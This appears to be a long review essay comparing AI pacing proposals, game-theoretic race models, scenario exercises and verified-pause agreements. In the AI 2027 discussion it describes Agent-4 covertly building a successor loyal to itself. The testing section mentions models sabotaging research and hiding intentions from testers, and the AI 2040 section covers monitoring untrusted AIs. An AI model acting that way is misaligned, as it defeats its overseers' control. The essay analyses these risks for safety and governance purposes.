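Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates for Amodei's proposals. Its estimate for a limit on research compute comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Policy | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
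| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| At most 15% of compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the rapid self-improvement of AI |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because other research continues, although Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the gain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing it with leads of a few months between US companies. Both descriptions can be right, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

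*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same simulation and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The 15 percent limit has a larger effect because it reduces research immediately. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, capability research uses 64 percent of compute, so the limit would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters.

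*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) judges compute limits to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It recommends using both if politics allows, because compute limits have a more immediate effect and waiting periods do more later.

All of these figures are rough. Lifland's estimates for the longer waiting period are medians of wide distributions, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Only some of the simulation's settings come from data, and the others are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 settings in the AI Futures Model and uses 8 in its own model.

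Recent evidence has also surprised the forecasters. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. They now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Waiting periods have more effect when takeoff is fast, so a similar error could make the estimated delays wrong too.

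### From months to safety

Estimating how much a delay would reduce risk requires assuming how dangerous full-speed development would be and how much a month of research would help. The takeoff model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes both assumptions. The table shows the results for several delays, using the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75 percent as the starting risk. Each delay is a pause at the start of the takeoff period, with compute fixed.

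| Delay | Risk at Gan's safety productivity | Risk at half that productivity | Risk if nobody learns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| 4 months | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 5 years | 3% | 14% | 78% |

The 60–90 day waiting period is closest to the second row, because the takeoff period ends at about the point where AI can do nearly all white-collar work. However, much of its delay would come after the start, and late delays reduce risk less in Gan's main scenario. They could be more useful if stronger AI helps with alignment.

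Amodei argues in his September essay that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, which implies that alignment research becomes more productive as models become more capable, at least up to the present level.

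Amodei's November essay rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster and says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". These include careful training, better ways to see what a model is doing, and holding a model back if something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises this position as "operational excellence" plus moderate caution, and objects that Amodei asserts it without argument. The position resembles the role of the safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a developer that is careful enough can be safe.

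Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require "many years of slowdown". On this view, companies would need more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

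Neither side says how much risk a year of research removes, and their claims about time conflict less than they seem to. In the table, two years of research at Gan's productivity greatly reduces the risk, from 75 percent at full speed to 18 percent, but 18 percent is not very small. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the same two years would lower it to about 4 percent. People who agree about how productive alignment research is could therefore still disagree about whether two years is enough.

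### What each proposal assumes about safety

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines pacing as delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of capability. Each way of pacing AI involves some assumption about safety, although the definition doesn't mention it.

A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, development stops until the company answers their concerns. This rule works like the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the auditors have to work out where the threshold is.

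A monthly risk cap limits the hazard directly. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, about 1 percent a month for each of three companies, which it admits is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. As with Gan's ceiling, the total risk still grows with time. Three companies at the cap would reach a 40 percent chance of disaster in 17 months and 59 percent in 30.

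A minimum share of compute for safety research assumes that more compute produces more safety knowledge. A limit on capability research frees compute but doesn't guarantee that it goes to safety. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a 20 percent limit, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts towards the limit, which prevents an obvious form of cheating but may discourage some useful alignment research. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the time to set up a more durable policy.

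Waiting periods can slow the cycle in which AI builds better AI, but they can give people time to test each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a waiting period of at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, during which a company may use a new model only for safety testing. The period might have to lengthen because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, take longer to appear.

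The projected delays leave out any benefit from this testing. A 14-day test that revealed a model was sabotaging research could be worth far more than the two weeks it added to the schedule, but if the model could hide its intentions from the testers, the test might produce only false confidence. The projections also leave out any benefit from Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment.

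### The dispute over safety cases

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects companies to continue much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

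Westover argues that even perfect judgments about deployment would not be enough, because a thief could steal a model or the methods behind it before any auditor objected. Waiting for a failed safety case before stopping also leaves little margin if stopping proves harder than expected, and other countries may not believe a promise to stop later.

The AI Futures Project's own August proposals contain the best reply. A fixed limit on research compute slows safe and dangerous work alike, and most of the delay it produces comes at fairly low capability levels. Rules based on assessed risk would slow development only when it became dangerous. They would also reward precautions other than delay.

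That reply assumes competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies and government. The August proposals state this assumption and add that limits on near-term risk may not encourage long-term alignment research. They rank risk caps as the best system in principle but say they would probably need more preparation than simpler rules. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do before anyone can assess the risk reliably. Westover would start immediately with simple restrictions, such as banning companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, and develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

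## How do scenario games decide whether alignment succeeds?

Players in a scenario game will want to know what happened to the AI system they have just launched, so the game needs someone who can tell whether a new system is safe. A rule based on assessed risk has the same requirement.

In most of these games, players acting as governments and AI companies negotiate, spend limited resources such as money or researchers, and choose which actions to announce and which to hide. After each round, a facilitator works out the consequences and describes the new state of the world. The facilitator can decide whether a powerful AI obeys its makers by using a progress track that advances with research, a dice roll, an answer fixed secretly before play begins, or personal judgment.

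### Intelligence Rising

Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). It grew out of looser role play in which the facilitator decided almost everything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events, mostly of this looser kind, with between 3 and 70 participants. In the closing summary of one game, set in 2035, somebody had built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 percent. The game had no rule for determining whether the AGI was actually safe, so that was up to the facilitator.

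The later version has more rules. Its eight players run the US and Chinese governments, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a few units of "talent", meaning AI researchers, and rolls one die for each unit it assigns to a project. A 5 or 6 is a success, according to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. If a project needs only one success, its chance is 33 percent with one unit of talent, 70 percent with three and 91 percent with six. Each organisation also takes two other actions a round, such as hacking a rival or promoting a law, and at least one must be public. A game lasts four to six rounds of about half an hour each.

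A team wins if it safely develops AGI or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of narrower systems that together can do most tasks. It can also win by holding a large enough lead in military power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops AGI or comprehensive AI services without sufficient safety measures. Players research those measures with talent they could otherwise use to get ahead, so working on safety slows them down, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the research also accumulates, and a dice roll at the end can still result in failure.

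In an online game that its players later wrote up, the US team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most capability research, but companies that no player controlled carried on. When China came close to winning through cyber power, the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet used the opportunity to try to build AGI, judging that the safety research already done gave it fairly good odds of avoiding disaster. China attacked the company's headquarters, which left it with one unit of talent, and Alphabet's roll for AGI failed. China then spent years checking its own AI services before deploying them. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the system was safe, and China won.

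Avin and colleagues report that in almost all games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they had, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and was easier to establish early in the game or when players recognised a common threat. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It found that a race usually develops between the technology firms, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally, as Axios reports.

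The racing is partly a product of the rules, under which either one team wins or every team loses. One of the US players in the online game wanted a version in which all the teams could win together. Players also often neglected safety inside their firms, and this is more informative because the rules gave them a reason to be careful. A firm that builds AGI without enough safety measures loses along with everyone else.

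### The same turn under different rules

The choice of rule can change which decision is best. Suppose a company can launch AGI now or spend a turn on safety research first. Each turn it waits, there is a 25 percent chance that a rival launches first. A safe launch is worth 10 to the company, and every other outcome is worth 0.

If the facilitator uses a fixed dice roll, the company rolls a ten-sided die when it launches, and the system is safe on a 5 or below, however much research the company has done. Launching now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. Waiting a turn to do research is worth only 0.75 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.75, because the research doesn't improve the odds of a safe roll.

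Now suppose the company has a marker that starts at 5 on a ten-space research track. Each turn of safety research moves the marker up four spaces, to a maximum of 10. The company rolls the same die, but the system is safe if the result is no higher than the marker. Launching now is still worth 5, but waiting a turn is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.75. In a stricter version, the system is safe only if the marker has reached 10. One turn of research is then worth nothing by itself, because the company needs two to reach 10.

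| Rule | Launch now | One turn of safety research | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dice roll | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Research track sets the odds | 5.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Research track must be complete | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |

The company should launch immediately under the first rule, wait one turn under the second and wait two turns under the third. Players who don't know which rule the facilitator is using could conclude that caution is useless, or that it always helps, when their result only reflects that game's scoring rule.

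A facilitator could also write down a secret number from 1 to 10 before play begins, and declare a launch safe if the company's marker has reached that number. If every number is equally likely, the odds for a single launch are the same as when the track sets them. But the same secret number applies to every company, so if one launches safely with its marker at 7, the others learn that 7 is enough. They couldn't learn this if each launch were decided by a fresh roll.

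### The AI Futures Project's exercise

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player plays the AI and the others play people with influence over how AI develops. AI abilities advance at the pace forecast in the group's scenario *AI 2027*. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is an account by a participant who played a misaligned AI. In a more recent session, the AI player drew goals from a set that included aligned, misaligned and mixed goals.

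In that session, one player therefore knew whether the AI was aligned, and the others had to infer it from the AI's behaviour. Unlike the mathematical models, this setup can represent a developer who is confident but wrong. However, the organisers choose how often the AI draws bad goals, and the facilitator has to decide whether a given piece of safety research would expose or change those goals.

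The participant in that session had also played a version in which the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. The US led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the newer session, China was the competent and worried country, but it had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. Two games are very little evidence, but the participant attributed the humans' victory to the pause, and the organisers had decided before play began which government would want one.

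### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its researchers have run hundreds of simulations to prepare officials, companies and academics for disruption by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each "Day After AGI" exercise begins with a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

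*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such crisis. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and had to recommend a response.

These exercises don't need a rule for deciding whether alignment succeeds, because the organisers choose what has gone wrong in advance and the resulting recommendation doesn't have to be tested against a superintelligence. The exercises can therefore show what officials would lack in a crisis, such as information or legal powers, but not how likely the crisis is or whether more alignment research would have prevented it.

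### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

In a written scenario, the writers choose every player's moves. The AI Futures Project has published two such scenarios and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for the first. The two scenarios differ greatly in how much time they allow for alignment.

| Scenario | Time spent on alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | About two months, by an AI for its own purposes | Human extinction |
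| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A few months | An obedient superintelligence and an irreversible concentration of power |
| *AI 2040* | About a decade | A gradual handover to AIs that people have good reason to trust |

In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional US company has an AI called Agent-4 that makes its research 50 times as fast. The company doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the race ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which solves the alignment problem but uses the solution to design a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* recalls this work as taking ten simulated years of research in two real months.

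In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to a weaker model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. This works within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and they consider its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. So having two endings doesn't mean they estimate that alignment succeeds half the time.

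AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, which is what the group thinks should happen. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make all AI research public and raise the permitted level of capability together. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, explains its alignment plan in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Developers don't need to trust these AIs at first, because they keep them in guarded data centres, read their reasoning and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. The developers then use the AIs' work to build others that will do honest alignment research. Those AIs do tens of billions of researcher-years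 of work, and in the best case they replace today's systems with more mathematical ones that people can prove are safe. Around 2040, governments give the AIs final say over a few critical powers, such as the use of nuclear weapons.

Tens of billions of researcher-years is at least 10,000 times the upper limit in the earlier example of a log-uniform prior. If effort is what alignment needs, this plan supplies an enormous amount of it. But most of that effort comes from AIs that nobody fully trusts at the start, so the plan depends on people being able to recognise good alignment research from AIs, which Bowkis and colleagues think is the hard part.

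The length of the wait in *AI 2040* comes mainly from politics. Alexander gives three main reasons not to take longer than a decade or two: treaties tend to collapse, a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips could eventually build a dangerous AI in secret, and better chips and algorithms would make cheating easier every year. None of these reasons is an estimate of how long alignment takes, so *AI 2040* has to assume that the research will fit into the time the treaty can provide. Alexander does say that after the handover, if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that time.

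*AI 2040 Plan A* presents the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and its consequences as a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as saying that a well-implemented Plan A would "probably" avoid loss of control, while a complete pause might well collapse within a decade or so. They worry most about a harmful AI getting through all the safeguards. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one author agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs good enough at philosophy to take over the remaining problems, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

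The group's technical roadmap for alignment covers a less favourable case, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by only 1 to 12 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports that the group calls the roadmap a very rough draft and thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result, even if the company follows the roadmap's advice. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says similarly that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. The short summary criticises Plan A for doing little to reward safety research, although the whole plan depends on that research succeeding.

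### What the organisers hope to learn

Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried to predict how real conflicts turned out. Experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and responded to one another predicted the actual decisions much more accurately.

This is good evidence that role play can help forecast what people will do, for example whether rivals will keep an agreement after a frightening accident. But it doesn't support the facilitator's ruling on whether an AI is aligned, because alignment depends on how the technology works. The ruling also affects the players' decisions, since players who have just watched a safety measure succeed may be more willing to race.

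The players also have to know their roles. Avin and colleagues found that many people had some idea of what a US president cares about, but far fewer knew what the head of an AI lab does. Players have also agreed to spend several hours on a game about AI, so they may take the dangers more seriously than the officials and executives they portray.

Some players are also dissatisfied with the rulings. A participant quoted in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies, but felt the game master had time only for quick improvised decisions. The AI Futures Project's exercise took this participant more than six hours, but a different game seemed to teach about as much in an hour and a half.

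Even with many more games, the share ending in disaster would be a poor guide to the probability of disaster, because players are sometimes asked to take unlikely actions. In the looser version of their game, Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic but not too conservative, and to choose an action they considered only 10 percent likely about one time in ten. This helps uncover unlikely events that matter, and the organisers consider such surprises one of the main benefits of role play.

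The organisers mostly don't claim that their games predict outcomes. Girven, writing about RAND's exercises, says the aim is to prepare people, not to predict. He values the record of the players' discussions and hesitations, which shows how people reason when events move faster than they can understand them. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for writing scenarios. It thinks most AI policy proposals look unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed, and that their supporters seldom try to write one.

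The group's experience of writing its plan supports this. It went back and added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop technology for verifying an agreement. It says the exercise changed its policy priorities. Countries that want to inspect each other's data centres will need that technology on time, however hard alignment turns out to be.

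## How much do the conclusions depend on the representation?

Suppose developers face a 75 percent chance of disaster at full speed, and everyone stops development for a year. The arithmetic below is only an illustration of how dangerous AI would be when work resumes, and it ignores any risk during the pause.

If the chance of disaster is fixed, the year leaves it at 75 percent. If safety is a precaution that slows development, a 75 percent risk means a safety level of 0.25. The year then changes the risk only if developers use it for precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Enough extra testing to raise the safety level to 0.6 would cut the risk to 40 percent.

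If a model uses a safety threshold, the answer depends on how far above it the developers are. Suppose the threshold rises by one unit a year, the hazard is the same at any distance above it, and the developers pause for a year. Developers who start 0.8 units above the threshold are safe within ten months, and they stay safe if they then advance no faster than the threshold rises. Developers who start 2 units above it are still 1 unit above it when the year ends, and if they return to full speed, their risk is 75 percent again.

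If a model represents safety knowledge as a stock, a year of research at Gan's figure of 0.086 a month lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.49, which gives a 39 percent chance of disaster.

All four calculations assume the same level of danger, so people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree completely about a one-year pause. The models' conclusions also seem to conflict on transparency, restraint by a single developer and the benefits of better safety methods. Only some of these conflicts come from how the models represent safety work.

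### What should rivals be able to see?

In the two-team example of the 2013 race model, public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 25 to 52 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

This result doesn't hold in every model where developers trade safety against performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites related work which found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a race where rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

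Fudenberg and Koh study information about what a rival is doing now, while there is still time to respond. A firm that secretly abandons pacing for a time L gains a lasting lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of the safety threshold. If g is 0.5 and the secret lasts 0.35 units of time, the lead is 0.175 units of capability, and the firm's profits are about 42 percent higher than if it had kept pacing. Earlier detection shrinks that reward. The 2013 race doesn't include this benefit of detection because the teams choose only once.

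A public ranking of AI models mostly shows companies who is ahead, while an inspector inside each company could tell them whether a rival is speeding up. Because these are different kinds of information, the case against the ranking doesn't apply to inspectors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers a much more radical policy, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research also makes every lab's models more dangerous, so a lab that does more research faces all the danger it adds. In the model, the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

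That result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. If labs publish late or keep some research private, they regain part of the advantage of being first. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Gan's other paper on rivalry, *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why this omission matters. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader, a figure Gan infers from assumptions about how quickly the follower could catch up. If those ideas spread half as fast, the leader could pause for about 15 months instead of 12 before being overtaken, and the global risk after its longest pause would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Publishing everything could therefore calm a race between domestic labs while shrinking the lead that lets their country slow down.

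### How much does rivalry speed up development?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same takeoff model as Gan's other papers. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

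If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps some value of its own, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times that value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee that it wins the prize.

At the racing pace, a month's delay by all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting over that month would reduce their expected payoff by only 0.25 percent. A rule common to all three would therefore slow them down a great deal.

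A lab that delays alone for a month loses the same 0.25 percent through discounting and another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, but it removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs could remove together. It would accept the delay only if the full reduction in hazard from all three delaying were at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

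The table separates the two reasons for racing. Without the contest, a randomly chosen lab wins the prize, regardless of its speed. Without the shared hazard problem, each lab counts the hazard from its own research as if all three labs had added the same amount.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
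| No shared hazard problem | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if the shared hazard problem is removed first, because the two multiply each other's effects. The average over both orders is 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent, and the shared hazard problem matters slightly more than the contest on average.

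Gan assumes that the labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the value of a head start so that this is their best choice. The contest's share is therefore whatever discounting and the shared hazard problem can't explain, so these shares don't measure how much of the real race is about winning.

Another possible explanation is that the labs think the danger is much smaller. If they put the risk at full speed below about 12 percent, they would race at least this fast even without a prize. In that case, persuading them that the danger was greater might slow them more than changing the prize.

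Choosing the common rule in the table also assumes that a 69-month wait is acceptable. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best common rule lowers the risk only to 47 percent.

### More rivals and smaller prizes

Additional labs make the race faster in this model. Two labs put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 53 percent risk, while four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own danger, individual labs can become more cautious as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

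Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more danger, but they divide a fixed amount of resources among the firms, whereas Gan gives every new lab as much compute as the existing ones. Merging two labs could therefore leave their combined compute unchanged in the first model but halve it in Gan's.

A smaller prize for winning has a more consistent effect. If the prize is a quarter of the labs' combined value instead of half, and a head start improves a lab's odds as much as before, three labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 percent of compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent.

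*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 race model with a way to share the prize. Firms promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and the promise takes effect only if every firm signs.

In the two-team example, suppose the winner gives away half of the prize, and both teams value a dollar given to good causes at 80 cents. After a safe win, the winner gets 0.9 instead of 1 and the loser gets 0.4 instead of 0. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both now choose complete safety, and each team's average payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.65. If capabilities are public, the risk falls from 52 to 32 percent.

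Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. They also recognise the harder problem that the winner may be powerful enough to escape the courts.

Prize sharing works in the other models for the same reason. In RAND's model, a country gains less by accelerating when first and second place are worth similar amounts. In Tan's model, guaranteeing the second player enough of the prize removes the rush to deploy.

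### What can one developer achieve alone?

If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. The reduction is smaller because the other two labs are still dangerous and still compete with each other.

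With milder restraint, one lab acting alone achieves a similar fraction of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together. If one lab cuts its research to 5 percent of compute, the risk falls to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three do so.

When one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount.

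A single developer can reduce the risk of disaster much more in the 2013 race model. In its two-team example, one team's binding promise of complete safety cuts the risk from 25 to about 6 percent. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster in this model, so there is no risk if the careful team wins.

When racing has a fixed chance of catastrophe, a state that pauses alone usually loses to its rival. In the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races against an equal rival that pauses wins 82 percent of the time, so one state's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent.

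A pause by one country looks far more effective in *Agreements Have a Clock*. If the leading country pauses for 12 months and moves its capability compute to safety research, the global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. The follower starts behind and relies heavily on the leader's ideas, so its progress slows as it catches up. In Gan's model, the domestic labs are equally advanced, so a pause by one does not slow the others in this way.

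The result also depends on the danger ending everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff period, for example because that country can then stop the other. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period, the leader's pause lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

Including a foreign rival can reverse the effect of a domestic rule. In one comparison, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a disaster from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up with very capable and poorly protected systems. A rule that gives 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41 percent.

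### How long can two countries keep a verified pause?

If both countries pause for 24 months and continue their safety research, the global risk falls to 7 percent. (It is 79 percent if the follower's danger continues after the leader has finished.) Each country could still gain by secretly resuming development, so the agreement needs inspections.

Gan illustrates this with invented payoffs. A country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts development and both end up in the race. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery makes cheating no better than complying, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspections that only just deter cheating would therefore fail to catch about two thirds of attempts in time.

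The inspections get more expensive over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap between them stays the same. Inspectors have less time to discover cheating, so they must look harder.

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under restraint than under racing, so neither will accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than that. The inspections needed to deter the follower lower each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause and by 1.80 after two years. The reduction reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, the last date at which both countries would still agree to continue the pause.

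| Change to the example | Last month with an agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Matching the leader's safety research helps because it makes restraint safer and therefore more valuable. Equal compute hurts because it would let a follower that is still six months behind catch up in 4.4 months, so deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. If the cost were half the assumed amount, however, such countries could begin an agreement.

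These dates depend on the assumption that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's main scenario, a cheating follower would overtake the paused leader, but after a 36-month pause the leader would still complete the takeoff period first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The risks in the payoffs are also lower than those in the takeoff model. When Gan uses the model's own risks, an open race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Inspections then become too expensive after month 10.4. If the probability of disaster were fixed, the threat would not become more believable over time.

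### When does better safety lead to more danger?

People with better protection often take more risk. For example, a driver with good brakes may go faster. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* explains that it can cancel some or all of the benefit of AI safety work, or even outweigh it, but leaves open how large the effect is for AI.

Safety research can increase the risk of disaster by making a lab willing to launch. For example, a lab might value a safe launch at 10, a disaster at −10 and no launch at 0. If launching carries a 60 percent risk of disaster, it is worth −2 on average, so the lab doesn't launch and the actual risk is zero. If research lowers the risk from launching to 40 percent, launching is worth 2 on average, so the lab launches and the actual risk rises to 40 percent.

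This can happen only if the lab was holding back because of the danger. If the lab would have launched at 60 percent anyway, the same research lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. Safety work is therefore more likely to backfire when developers have already agreed to wait than when they are all racing.

In Gan's racing model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they instead raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, the risk falls only to 66 percent.

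Gan applies this to a voluntary White House accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Suppose the audits made every lab spend 25 percent of its compute on safety. If capability research stayed at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 46 percent. But the racing labs raise capability research to the maximum of 75 percent, which leaves a risk of 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share leaves a risk of 4 percent. In this model, audits alone would be worth having, but they would be much less effective than audits combined with a speed limit.

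In other models, changing one parameter can reverse the conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace safely can start racing if overshooting the threshold becomes less dangerous. In RAND's fixed-risk example, cutting the shared penalty for acceleration from 3 to 1 turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, so two countries that might have held back both accelerate.

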